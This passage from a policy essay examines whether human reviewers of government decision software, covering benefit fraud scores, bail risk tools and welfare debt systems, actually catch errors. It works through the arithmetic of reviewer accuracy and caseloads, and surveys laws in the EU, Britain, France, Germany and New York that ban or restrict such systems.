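The case began in 2020, when about 170 drivers complained to the French regulator with the support of a French human rights organisation, and its outcome is still uncertain six years later. PPC Land cites an analysis finding that almost 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far has been annulled or is under legal challenge. Benefit claimants without an organisation behind them might never get as far as the drivers did. An order to stop using the system would probably help them more than a fine, because the agency would lose the savings it bought the software for.

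### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22, on which the Uber fine rests, as part of a separate package on data law, also called the Digital Omnibus. According to PPC Land, the proposal would turn the article from an individual right into a list of conditions under which an organisation may make solely automated decisions. It would also make clear that an organisation can decide by software alone even if a person could have made the decision.

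The proposal is not law. The member states' draft compromise left it out, and the present Article 22 applies while the EU institutions negotiate.

The change would have mixed effects on incentives, because an organisation that can openly automate a decision has less reason to pay for either a nominal reviewer or a real one. It would affect benefit agencies less than companies like Uber. The clarification about human alternatives concerns decisions that are necessary for a contract, while a benefit agency usually relies on a law that authorises its decisions.

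### Britain's safeguards and the duty to inquire

Britain allows most solely automated decisions, but with safeguards. Since 5 February 2026, when software alone makes a significant decision about someone, Article 22C of Britain's version of the GDPR has entitled that person to be told about it, to give their side, to have a human look at the case and to challenge the outcome (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). These rights don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved in making the decision, even if the software strongly influenced it.

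Article 22C gives agencies a reason to claim that their reviewers are meaningfully involved. Suppose software alone refuses one woman's claim, while an official refuses another's after reading the file and agreeing with a risk score. Only the first woman can use Article 22C to demand that a person look at her case. The second keeps any ordinary right of appeal, but Article 22C does not require the agency to tell her about the score, so she may not know what to challenge.

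Huq argues that an older rule of public law fills part of this gap. In the 1970s, a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, abandoned an approved plan to replace its grammar schools. It had little time to select pupils for those schools, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

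The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock considered whether he had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without their help.

In Huq's view, an authority that relies substantially on a system's recommendation must find out whether the system suits the decision and how reliable it is. The more it relies on the system, the more it should find out. A benefit office whose staff almost always follow a fraud score would therefore need to know how often the score is wrong.

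This would improve the incentive, since the duty falls on the authority, which cannot fulfil it by adding a signature. A reviewer who approves everything would even weaken the authority's position, because relying so heavily on the software would call for more thorough inquiries.

The difficulty is that the courts require little inquiry. They mostly let the authority decide what to look into, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court explained that missing information must be so important that the decision is irrational without it. An agency with a supplier's accuracy report might satisfy the courts even if nobody had measured how its reviewers performed.

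Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, questions whether this standard is enough and suggests that courts could review decisions more closely where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because an authority that relies heavily on a system may need to know how reliable the system is to make a rational decision. Either way, a claimant would first have to learn that software was involved and then go to court, usually within three months. Winning would normally lead to a new decision, which would cost the agency very little.

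### Proof and public approval

A stronger law would put the burden of proof on the agency, which could not rely on its reviewers until it had shown that they improve decisions. At present, an agency can usually continue to rely on them even if nobody has measured whether their oversight works.

Green's proposal combines this rule with public approval. The agency publishes a written justification, with experimental evidence where necessary, before a democratic body approves or rejects the system. This is institutional oversight because it concerns whether an agency may use a system, while a caseworker or judge reviews only individual outputs.

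A large agency could afford to test how often its reviewers correct the software's errors. To estimate that share within about 10 percentage points, it needs roughly 100 errors. If the software is right 95% of the time, the agency would have to test about 2,000 cases and establish the right answer in each. At an hour per case, this would take one employee about 14 months. For an office that handles 20,000 cases a month, the cost is small compared with that of employing the 36 reviewers. A council with 200 cases a month would need ten months just to collect 2,000 cases. Small councils could share a test, but judges in Wisconsin and Utah used the same scores so differently that a result from one place may not hold in another.

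An agency trying to evade the rule would likely test its best reviewers under generous conditions, then cut their time after approval. To prevent this, the approval could specify staffing and time per case, and lapse if the agency reduces them. An agency might also call a new system a pilot or an update to avoid a new review. The law would have to limit how many people a pilot can affect, and require new approval for any change that affects which people the system selects or refuses.

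Public approval takes time, and a legislature can properly examine only a limited number of systems. Agencies will also object that publicity helps fraudsters. That is a fair reason to keep exact selection rules secret, but not to conceal error rates or how much time reviewers get.

A more serious objection is that voters may not care much about the people affected. The Dutch inquiry found politicians among those responsible for the childcare affair, so an elected body might well have approved the system. But a public approval process could have helped in Australia. Robodebt's averaging was simple enough for any welfare lawyer to understand, and a published justification would have let outsiders object before the first debt notice went out.

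### Published data and minimum review times

Publishing data would make nominal oversight easier to discover. But if agencies had to publish only override rates, a manager could make the rates look good by telling staff to override one output in 20, whether or not it was wrong.

The agency should therefore also publish how often the software and the final decisions were wrong, based on a random sample of reinvestigated cases. It should break these figures down by group where numbers are large enough to protect people's privacy. Reinvestigation is the main cost. An agency could evade the rule by choosing a convenient definition of an error. DWP, for example, counts every refusal of a flagged request as a success for its model. An independent body should set the definition and check the sample.

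A minimum review time is easier to enforce because the software can record how long each file stays open. But a fixed minimum of 15 minutes wastes time on simple cases, and staff can get around it by leaving a file open while they do something else.

A limit on the average number of cases per reviewer would be harder to evade. A limit of 28 cases a day would allow 15 minutes per case in a seven-hour day, or 560 cases per reviewer in a month of 20 working days. The agency would need 36 reviewers for its 20,000 cases however fast they worked. It would therefore save no money by rushing them, and they could spend less time on easy files and more on difficult ones.

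The agency could still reduce the number of cases that count as needing review.

### Making the institution pay

If the agency were liable, it would have to pay for the errors it leaves uncorrected and could not pass the cost on to the reviewer. How much it paid would depend heavily on how many victims came forward.

If careful review corrected 300 more wrongful refusals a month than nominal review, or 3,600 a year, the extra £1.24 million would come to about £344 per corrected refusal. Careful review would then be cheaper if the agency had to find every victim of nominal review, repay the benefit owed, and pay each of them more than £344 in compensation.

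Suppose each wrongful refusal withholds £1,200, and only one victim in five claims it back. The agency keeps the money it owes the other four. Careful review costs the agency £1,544 per corrected refusal, of which £1,200 is the benefit and £344 is staff time. Nominal review would cost as much only if each successful claimant received about £7,700, including about £6,500 in compensation. Few legislatures would approve a payment that large for a £1,200 loss.

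Agencies could further reduce the compensation they pay by making claims difficult, settling them in secret or blaming a careless employee. They might also become too lenient, because compensation for wrongful refusals gives staff no reason to avoid wrongful approvals. Bail courts might become too strict if they had to compensate only the victims of released defendants.

Requiring the agency itself to find the people it wrongly refused would deal with much of this problem, because it would then gain little from most people not appealing. Reinvestigating a random sample of refusals identifies only the wrongful ones in that sample, but it also gives a rough estimate of the total. If the estimate is 3,600 a year and the agency has compensated 700 people, the law could require it to reopen past refusals until it has found most of the others.

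## When oversight cannot work, and what should follow

The proposal would ban or limit systems that people cannot properly oversee, so its scope depends on what "cannot" means. A benefit office with too few reviewers can hire more, but a bail judge has no way to know in advance whether a defendant will return to court. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by twenty researchers from psychology, computer science, law and other fields, accepts that oversight "may not be humanly possible" in some settings but leaves open what should happen there.

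### Four obstacles

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a reviewer needs in order to prevent harm. The reviewer must be able to take an action that would avert it ("causal power") and know enough about the danger and the action ("epistemic access"). The reviewer must also be able to stay attentive and carry out a decision ("self-control"), and want to prevent the harm ("fitting intentions"). An agency can replace a reviewer who doesn't care about errors, so bad intentions rarely make oversight impossible. The other conditions can fail in four ways.

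| Obstacle | Example | Would money remove it? | Would a change in the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer cannot know the right answer | A judge predicting whether a defendant will return | Only if the missing fact exists and someone can find it | Only if a rule keeps evidence out |
| The reviewer lacks time | A clerk with two minutes per file | Yes | Yes, by capping caseloads |
| The reviewer lacks the power to depart from the output | A clerk whose supervisor punishes overrides | Rarely | Usually |
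| The reviewer cannot act before the harm | An official who reviews a suspension after the rent is due | Sometimes, by speeding up the review | Often, by delaying the decision until the review |

Lack of knowledge is the hardest of these to fix. South Africa's grant tribunal could not tell a loan from a wage because the rules kept out new evidence, and changing the rules would solve that. But no rule change or extra funding would let a judge know what a defendant will do next month. The judge may still predict better than the score by knowing things it leaves out, so uncertainty makes oversight impossible only when the reviewer has nothing reliable to add.

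Gaube and colleagues recommend what they call systemic oversight, as distinct from correcting single outputs in real time, for errors that show up only across many files. Where only an analyst with all the data can find these errors, the law should require such an analyst.

A reviewer may also seem to have power without having it. Sterz and colleagues call this a "pseudo-option" and give the example of a stop button that doesn't work. A benefit office creates a pseudo-option if caseworkers can click "disagree" but a supervisor routinely restores the software's answer. A legislature could give the caseworker's decision legal effect unless the supervisor records a reason for reversing it.

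Keeping payments going until an official confirms a refusal does not help when the investigation itself causes the harm, or when the software acts faster than anyone can follow. Gaube and colleagues think that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which many AI agents interact, and that such systems may need built-in limits before anyone uses them.

If money or a new rule would remove the obstacle to oversight, the law can make the agency wait until then to use the system, or limit its use to the number of cases current reviewers can handle. A permanent ban makes sense only where the obstacle would remain. Otherwise an agency could lose a useful system for good because of a temporary budget shortfall.

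### More flags than staff can check

Suppose a model flags 10,000 benefit claims a month as fraudulent, and the agency stops each payment unless a reviewer clears the claimant. One flag in five is wrong, so 2,000 honest people stand to lose their money each month. The reviewers have 700 hours a month in total and a proper check takes 30 minutes, so they can properly check only 1,400 of the 10,000 claims.

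In 700 hours, at 30 minutes per check, the reviewers can check 1,400 of the 10,000 flags, or 14%. If they choose at random, they will reach about 280 of the 2,000 honest claimants who were flagged. The other 1,720 or so lose their payments even if the reviewers never make a mistake. The agency could instead spread the 700 hours over all 10,000 flags, but that would leave only about four minutes for each check.

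Reviewers can catch more errors by choosing files more carefully. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) proposes two thresholds on the software's confidence score. The software decides the cases above the upper threshold and below the lower one, and people decide the ambiguous cases in between. If half of the 1,400 least certain flags are wrong, reviewers who check those would reach 700 honest claimants instead of 280.

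The gain shrinks as the agency adds staff. If the next 1,400 flags are wrong 30% of the time, doubling the number of reviewers would reach only 420 more honest people. Another 880 honest claimants would still be among the highest-confidence flags, which no reviewer would open. Muric and Minton found regions where additional review brings minimal benefit in both their calculations and their simulations.

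Checking every flag would take 5,000 hours a month, or about 36 full-time reviewers instead of five. If the agency won't pay for them, the law could limit it to acting on the 1,400 flags its staff can check. Most of the fraud the model has flagged would then continue. But four in five checks would uncover real fraud, so the agency would have a good reason to hire more reviewers. Without the limit, it can stop all 10,000 payments with its current five reviewers.

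### When review adds more errors than it removes

Reviewers with plenty of time can still make decisions worse. To restate the earlier condition for useful review in terms of errors, let *e* be the system's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly override. After review, the error rate is

*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

and review reduces errors only if

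*eh* > (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose reviewers catch half of the errors (*h* = 0.5) and spoil a tenth of the correct outputs (*f* = 0.1).

| System's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 40% | 26% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every row. They reduce errors only if the software is wrong more than about one time in six. In general, they reduce errors only if *e* is greater than *f*/(*h* + *f*). If an agency cuts its software's error rate from 20% to 5%, the same reviewers can therefore go from reducing errors to adding them.

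*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a study of when an environmental AI model should pass cases to a person, derives the rule that sending a group of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on those cases. The predicted break-even point was a reviewer accuracy of about 93%, and the measured one was between 90% and 95%. Because the rule applies only to the cases sent for review, people who would lower accuracy by reviewing every case may still raise it by reviewing those where the model is weakest.

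The arithmetic creates a problem for the proposal, because review helps most when the software is bad, and an agency might then cite the improvement as proof that its oversight works. Michigan's unemployment agency began using the MiDAS system in October 2013. According to legal scholar Aziz Huq's Psyche essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, about 85% of the 40,195 claims the algorithm tagged as fraudulent by 2015 were not fraudulent. When staff worked with the system, about 44% of the fraud findings were false.

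The two groups of claims may have differed, so the gap does not measure exactly how much the staff helped. But even if the staff halved the share of false accusations, almost half of the people they accused had done nothing wrong. The state imposed large penalties for fraud, and the agency's revenue from them rose from $3 million to $69 million. A law that required only that reviewers improve on the software could have let this continue. The law also needs to limit the share of final decisions that may be wrong.

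### Errors that do unequal harm

Counting errors gives wrongly leaving a family without income the same weight as an overpayment. Suppose software refuses 1,000 benefit claims, 50 of them wrongly. Reviewers reverse 25 of the wrongful refusals but also approve 95 claims that the software was right to refuse. The number of errors rises from 50 to 120, even though 25 fewer claims are wrongly refused.

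Suppose a wrongful refusal does *k* times as much harm as a wrongful approval. Without review, the harm is 50*k*. With review, it is 25*k* + 95, which is smaller if *k* is greater than 3.8. If refusing an honest family is at least four times as bad as paying someone who isn't entitled, the review is worth having even though it more than doubles the number of mistakes.

In a bail court, a judge who overrides software can reduce errors but increase harm. Suppose the software recommends release for 1,000 defendants, 200 of whom would miss court or be rearrested. The judge detains 100 of those 200, along with 80 of the 800 who would have returned to court without being rearrested. Errors fall from 200 to 180. But if a needless detention is twice as bad as a mistaken release, the total harm rises from the equivalent of 200 mistaken releases to 260.

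The direction of the override therefore matters as much as its accuracy. *Automation bias in the AI Act* suggests that, because oversight is meant to reduce the risks from AI, suppliers may have an incentive to encourage reviewers to correct too much rather than too little. Overcorrecting benefit refusals would be sensible if approving a doubtful claim costs little, but judges who did the same with recommendations to release would send more people to jail.

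Choosing *k* is a moral and political judgement, and a legislature should set it before anyone tests the reviewers. If the agency chose *k* afterwards, it could make almost any result look acceptable.

### The argument for a restriction

The case for stopping an agency from using a system can now be set out in steps:

1. The system makes or influences decisions that can seriously harm people, and some of its outputs are wrong.
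2. The law lets the agency use it because reviewers are supposed to catch those errors.
3. The reviewers cannot catch enough of them, and neither money nor a change in the rules would enable them to.
4. No other safeguard would reduce the harm to an acceptable level.
5. The agency has a better way to make the decision, which may be to let officials make it without the system.
6. The law should therefore stop the agency from using the system for that decision.

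Robodebt and the Dutch childcare affair show the harm these systems can do. The claim that the law relies on reviewers fits American courts well. Green writes that if the court in *Loomis* would not have allowed the score without a judge's oversight, there is little evidence for allowing it with that oversight. The claim fits European and British benefit decisions less well, because the law there can permit full automation with other safeguards. If reviewers fail there, the agency loses one safeguard but perhaps not its whole justification for using the system.

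Only a test in each office can show whether its reviewers catch enough errors, because the answer varies by office. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that call screeners in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores. Evidence from other places can justify asking for a test, but a legislature should not assume the result.

The first three steps show only that human oversight cannot justify the system, but something else might. A legislature could decide that the software is safe enough on its own, that officials would do worse without it, or that better testing can do what the reviewers couldn't. In each case the system would stay in use, and the legislature would be rejecting one of the last two premises.

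### Removing the reviewer

Walter wants the AI Act to limit or prohibit the oversight itself if his proposed tests show that it fails to prevent harm, makes the harm worse or adds a new bias. He doesn't want to abandon oversight in general, and cites Allegheny as a place where it worked.

Removing the human reviewers is reasonable for the system with a 5% error rate. They raise the rate to 12%, so removing them prevents seven errors in every 100 decisions and saves their wages. In Britain, removing them could also give claimants the right to demand human intervention, because that right applies only to solely automated decisions.

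But even if the reviewers fail their test, the software may not be fit to decide alone. Suppose the software is wrong 15% of the time, and reviewers correct only a tenth of its errors but wrongly change a tenth of its correct outputs, which raises the error rate to 22%. Removing them brings it back to 15%, which may still be far too high for decisions to cut off someone's income. Walter's remedy should therefore let the agency remove the reviewers only if the software passes a test of its own.

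It also assumes that reviewers are there only to make decisions more accurate. The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They also accept that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output. Together, these points favour giving the whole decision to a person when it is mainly a moral one, rather than having someone review it after the software has framed the question.

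### Keeping the system because officials may do worse

A restriction usually sends the decision back to an official, who may be worse than the system. Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city made worse predictions than the algorithm. If unaided officials are wrong 25% of the time, the software 15%, and officials using the software 18%, then banning the software because oversight fails would add seven errors to every 100 decisions.

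Returning decisions to people can make the results worse. Huq recounts in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that the American city of Flint had a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city stopped using the tool and let people choose where to look. They found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

This is a strong objection to any ban based only on the reviewers, but it is weaker when the software also changes how many decisions the agency makes. Suppose officials working alone investigate 1,000 claimants a month and wrongly accuse 25% of them, or 250 people. Software that accuses 10,000 people a month and is wrong about only 20% of them harms 2,000. Robodebt's harm grew in roughly this way, through the large number of investigations. When an agency has to decide every case anyway, as with eligibility for a grant,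 comparing error rates is fairer.

Software can also make the same mistake about everyone in the same position. Caseworkers may misread files in different ways, whereas a wrong software rule about irregular earnings affects every claimant who has them. This consistency can make the software's errors easier to find and correct, but they keep affecting the same group until someone corrects them.

Green points out that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform the decision in other ways. For instance, a court worried about missed hearings could send defendants text reminders, which would help without scoring them. The objection therefore needs evidence that the system beats the best practical alternative, not just officials working as they do now. Unaided officials may do worse than the software, which is a reason to test them too.

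### A well-calibrated machine decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq argues for changing what people can demand. He rejects four possible grounds for a general right to have a person decide.

- **Accuracy.** Where people and software can both do a task, he argues, software will often make fewer errors overall. American constitutional law also asks for a procedure with an acceptable rate of error, and does not promise each person the right answer.
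- **The person affected.** People may want to take part in the decision and give their reasons. Huq doubts that this interest is strong enough to support a general right, because the law often does without such participation already.
- **The quality of the state's reasoning.** Some critics object that software judges people by statistics about others. Huq replies that officials do not always have individual evidence either.
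- **Effects on society.** Software may increase the power of governments over citizens, but Huq doubts that scattered individuals could redress this by demanding a human decision one at a time.

Huq tentatively suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's common standards of performance. His meaning is broader than the statistical one, in which a risk score is well calibrated if about 30% of the people it rates at 30% do what it predicts. He adds that scholars still have to work out what due process, privacy and equality require of the tool.

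Huq prefers this right partly because he worries that a right to a human decision could get in the way of improving the software. *A Right to a Better Decision*, The Regulatory Review's commentary on his article, highlights this worry. He accepts that many of the tools governments now use are highly flawed, and he wants the law to push agencies to fix them.

He also prefers audits to individual appeals. In his essay for Psyche, he gives the example of predicted exam grades that favour wealthy schools. Wealthy parents are better able to appeal, so their children would win more corrections, some of them undeserved, while the inflated grades at their schools would stand. An auditor or ombudsman could examine the whole system, see whom its errors harm and require the designer to justify the design by comparison with the best technology available.

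Audits are well suited to finding errors that no caseworker can see, and Huq's point about appeals fits Robodebt, where a successful appeal helped only the person who made it. The right Huq proposes also overlaps with the restrictions more than its name suggests. MiDAS would have failed any serious test of calibration, and neither Huq nor a supporter of restrictions would have wanted Michigan to keep using it unchanged.

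However, a good audit does little for someone whose record is wrong. Huq himself describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. Nobody caught the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it. A system could pass every audit and still make this error for one applicant in a thousand. A person with access to the facts and enough time can correct it, so the agency should provide one, even if the software is more accurate overall.

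Industry performance is also a weak standard if the whole industry sells poor tools. Testing the calculations of Robodebt's software would not have revealed its fault, because the arithmetic was correct and the fault was in the legal rule it applied.

Huq limits his argument in ways that matter for bail and welfare. He considers software unsuitable where an agency lacks good historical data, where nobody can measure the thing that matters, or where the question is about causes. He notes the objection that there is no good measure of a person's propensity to violence. He also excludes decisions with an ethical component, at least for the foreseeable future. His argument may therefore cover predicting whether a defendant will miss court, but it does not cover deciding how much risk justifies jailing someone.

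### Discretion and trustworthiness

Green's answer depends on the kind of decision and the quality of the algorithm. A decision needs more discretion if the official must apply vague or conflicting goals to cases that nobody could classify in advance. An algorithm is trustworthy if rigorous tests show that it is accurate and fair at the task, if the data measure the right outcome, and if outsiders can examine its code, its training data and how its developers built it. This evidence must be stronger when an error can do more harm.

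| | Low need for discretion | High need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, mostly or entirely. The algorithm plays a part only where rigorous research shows a benefit. | People decide alone. |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely. | People decide, mostly or entirely. The algorithm plays a part only where rigorous research shows a benefit. |

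When the decision needs little discretion but the algorithm is poor, people remain in charge by default. In South Africa, for example, it is fairly simple to decide whether someone's income is below R624, but the automated checks were unreliable because they used outdated databases. Officials might still use such a tool if research showed that they made better decisions with it.

Green would not use a poor algorithm, even as advice, for a decision that needs a lot of discretion. His position would rule out an untested score for deciding whether to remove a child from home, even with the usual compromise of letting a social worker overrule it.

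A trustworthy algorithm can decide questions that need little discretion, such as whether an applicant's age matches a reliable register. People may still supervise it, but Green warns that too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. This is the only combination of trustworthiness and discretion for which he would come close to Walter's remedy.

If the algorithm is trustworthy but the decision needs a lot of discretion, officials should decide alone unless research shows that they do better with the algorithm. Accuracy is not enough, because the algorithm may draw their attention away from what it leaves out. Green treats the four cells as the ends of two scales, so the more discretion a decision needs, the better the algorithm should be.

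How a fraud flag should be treated depends on what the agency does with it. Choosing which claims to check needs little discretion, and a well-tested model could do most of it if the check does little harm. Deciding whether a claimant lied needs more discretion, because an official may have to judge whether a mistake was honest. The flag alone should therefore not stop a payment. The way the Department for Work and Pensions counts successes also raises some doubt about how far to trust the flag.

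Bail decisions normally require high discretion, because the judge has to weigh the risk against the defendant's liberty. The method behind COMPAS is secret, so by Green's standard judges should not see its scores at all. The Public Safety Assessment's factors and weights are public, but a court should still use it only if the court's own judges decide better with it, which the interim results from Dane County did not show. In the mid-Atlantic city, where the law let judges consider only the risk of misconduct, the decision required less discretion, and the case for following a good algorithm was stronger.

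That last example shows a weakness in the table. A legislature or agency can make a decision look simple by writing a narrower rule. South Africa's bank check needed no discretion once the government treated every deposit as income, but that narrow rule caused the injustice. Someone has to decide whether the rule is fair before deciding how much discretion it needs.

### Perfect review and blanket bans

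Some uses of software would be wrong even if oversight worked perfectly. Green argues that even reviewers who followed every accurate output and rejected every inaccurate or biased one could not prevent the harm from a system that violates human rights, expands surveillance or entrenches inequality. Suppose police cameras could identify everyone at a political demonstration without a single mistake. Reviewers would have no errors to correct, but people might still stay away from the next demonstration.

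He adds that better oversight could make such systems harder to oppose, because the agency could point to its quality control. He therefore wants lawmakers to decide first whether a use crosses a "red line", and to ask about reviewers only if it doesn't. Critics place facial recognition and predictive policing, which forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it, beyond that line. Their opponents can fairly reply that some uses, such as finding a missing child, are different. That dispute is about privacy, equality and police power, so measuring *h* or *f* will not settle it.

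Green also rejects a ban on all government algorithms. Relying on human judgement alone would bring back the inconsistency and prejudice that led agencies to try software, even in simple decisions that a well-tested program makes better. A ban would also stop DWP from automatically approving requests for an advance, so honest claimants with no money would have to wait for an employee to read each request.

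A law can instead restrict the part of a system's work that people cannot oversee. It could let software approve claims but not refuse them, or let a fraud model choose which files an official reads but not suspend anyone's payments. In the example with 10,000 flags, the agency could keep its model and act on only 1,400 flags a month until it hired more staff. If the system would be unsafe or not worth using under any such limit, the agency should stop using it for that decision.

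## Bans and limits in law

Governments have banned or limited some of the software that public bodies use to judge people, but rarely because reviewers had failed to catch its errors. Some laws forbid using software for certain purposes, such as predicting crime from a person's character. Other restrictions depend on how the software works, how much judgement the decision needs, or whether the agency has carried out certain checks. In the Netherlands, a court stopped one system and a city abandoned another.

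### Purposes the AI Act forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain practices regardless of how well people oversee them. The bans have applied since February 2025. In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems but left these bans in force and added two more.

The ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c) covers AI that evaluates or classifies people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the score leads to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to where the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. A benefit office that delayed claims because of a score based on parking fines would risk breaking the ban.

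Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a ranking or a label can count as a score, and paying debts or dealing with the police can count as social behaviour. A score made with the help of AI only has to be capable of leading to the harmful treatment, so an agency can't avoid the ban on social scoring by having an official sign the refusal.

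The guidelines allow lawful evaluations with a specific, legitimate purpose, especially where a law specifies the relevant data and keeps the consequences proportionate. A fraud model that compares declared income with bank records would probably qualify, though one that used less relevant facts might not. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reports that the ban covers welfare agencies that score people on unrelated personal data such as origin and race. The guidelines are not legally binding, so a court could interpret the ban differently.

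One of the Commission's examples resembles a bail score. An asylum authority uses cameras and motion sensors in a refugee camp to work out, over time, which migrants might try to abscond. The Commission thinks the ban may apply if the other conditions are met. A bail score also predicts whether someone will abscond, but it uses court records, which are much more closely related to the decision.

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act bans AI that assesses the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or on their personality traits. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, points out that this does not prohibit crime prediction as such. "Solely" here describes the evidence behind the prediction, whereas in Article 22 of the GDPR it means that no person takes a real part in the decision. A police force therefore can't avoid the ban by having a person review the prediction,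 but it might avoid it by adding another relevant fact to the evidence.

The article also exempts systems that help people assess someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. This exemption fits a detective investigating a burglary better than a judge predicting a defendant's future behavior.

National authorities enforce Article 5, and each member state decides how far they may fine its public bodies.

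### Self-revising software and decisions without discretion

In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council reviewed, before it took effect, a bill that let agencies make more individual decisions by algorithm alone. The Council upheld the bill but ruled that an agency may not use an algorithm as the sole basis for a decision if the algorithm can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation. It reasoned that the agency must understand the system well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled their case.

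This restriction is narrower than a ban on machine learning. An agency could still use a model that it trains on past claims and then freezes, because that model does not revise its rules while in use. It could even keep a model that adjusts its weights every night if it properly checked each new version. But that check could be as nominal as any caseworker's. If a manager signs off on each version without testing it, the agency has not validated the model.

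The French limit applies only to fully automated administrative decisions. It does not cover criminal courts or officials who decide with advice from software. A person who receives an unlawful decision can ask an administrative court to annul it.

Section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act, as enacted in 2016, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine only if another legal rule permits it and the decision leaves the authority no room for judgement. With such a permission, a program may charge a permit fee that is fixed by law, but if the law lets the authority choose whether to waive the fee in cases of hardship, an official has to decide.

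This is only half of Green's test, which also requires the algorithm to be trustworthy. An unreliable program could qualify in Germany as long as it applied a strict rule. The debts in Robodebt, for example, depended on what people had earned each fortnight. That was a question of fact, so a ban on automating discretion might not have prevented the income averaging.

Germany's separate rule for social benefits deals better with that problem. Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, as enacted, allows full automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. It also requires the authority to consider relevant facts that the claimant supplies and the automatic process would not have found. A South African applicant whose bank deposit was a loan would have benefited from such a rule. But software can't identify the loan as a reason to involve an official if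 it has no information about it, so the protection depends largely on whether the form gives the claimant somewhere to explain the deposit.

Both German rules leave decision support alone, and the person affected usually has to enforce them by objecting and then going to court.

Laws that cover only fully automated decisions can also stop applying when another law requires human oversight. *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated Decision-Making* (Popescu Ljungholm, 2026) discusses the legal scholar Claudio Sarra's argument that the AI Act puts a person into every high-risk decision, and that the person's formal presence can then take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Sarra would avoid this by asking whether the review was really independent of the software's output, a test close to the one in the EU's guidance on Article 22.

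### New York's unused ban

New York came close to enacting the proposal's second rule. The New York State Senate's *legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2023), known as the LOADinG Act, would have barred state agencies from using or buying automated systems for public benefits, or for anything else with a material impact on people's rights or welfare, without "continued and operational meaningful human review". The ban would have included software that only supports an official's decision. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2024.

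Under the act, review counted as meaningful if the reviewers understood the system and its risks, had training in using it, and had the authority to change its decisions. The act set no minimum time per case, so trained clerks with two minutes per file could have met the definition. It also did not require the agency to show that reviewers caught errors.

An agency also had to assess each system before using it, at least every two years afterwards, and before any material change. The assessment included tests for accuracy and bias. If the assessment found "discriminatory or biased outcomes", the agency had to stop using the system and any information it had produced. Neither poor accuracy nor poor reviewing triggered this duty on its own.

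The duty to stop was also hard to interpret. The act required tests across a long list of characteristics, from race to lawful source of income, and a large enough test will nearly always find some difference between groups. It called for agencies to outline ways of reducing such differences but set no threshold at which they had to stop, so an agency could have argued that it was still fixing the problem.

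The legislature exempted itself and the courts, so the act did not cover bail scores. It also left federal programmes out of the definition of public benefits, although the clause on people's rights and welfare might have covered some of them. The act named no regulator and set no penalty. Agencies had to publish their assessments and send them to the governor and legislative leaders, and one of the people responsible for review had to sign each assessment.

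The Empire Center, a New York think tank, called the act a gift to public employee unions that would keep technology from doing state employees' current work. The text partly supports this criticism, since it barred agencies from using automated systems to replace staff or take over their duties. But the legislature could have met the objection by dropping the job protections while still requiring good review.

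In New York, by contrast, an amendment that Governor Hochul signed on 14 February 2025 removed the LOADinG Act's requirements for human review and impact assessments but kept its protections for employees, according to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*. The removed requirements were not due to start until a year after the original act became law, so no agency ever had to follow them.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025), which became law that December, brought back the assessments and the duty to stop using biased systems, and extended both to local government. It did not bring back the ban on systems without human review. It mentioned tools "permitted" with such review, but the section it cited only required agencies to publish a list of their tools.

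The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026) repealed this version too. The repeal became law on 13 February 2026, according to BillTrack50 (2026), again before the assessments were due to start. The section that contained the ban is now the New York State Senate's *Disclosure of automated employment decision-making tools used by state agencies* (2026), which requires agencies to list the software they use for employment decisions. The state must also keep an inventory of its AI systems. A New Yorker flagged by a benefits model might find the model in the inventory, but can't use either version of the act to stop it.

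### The federal order to stop non-compliant AI

American federal agencies have already had to follow a rule on their use of AI. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued the memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It gave agencies a year to put minimum safeguards in place for each "high-impact" use of AI and required them to "safely discontinue" any use that did not comply.

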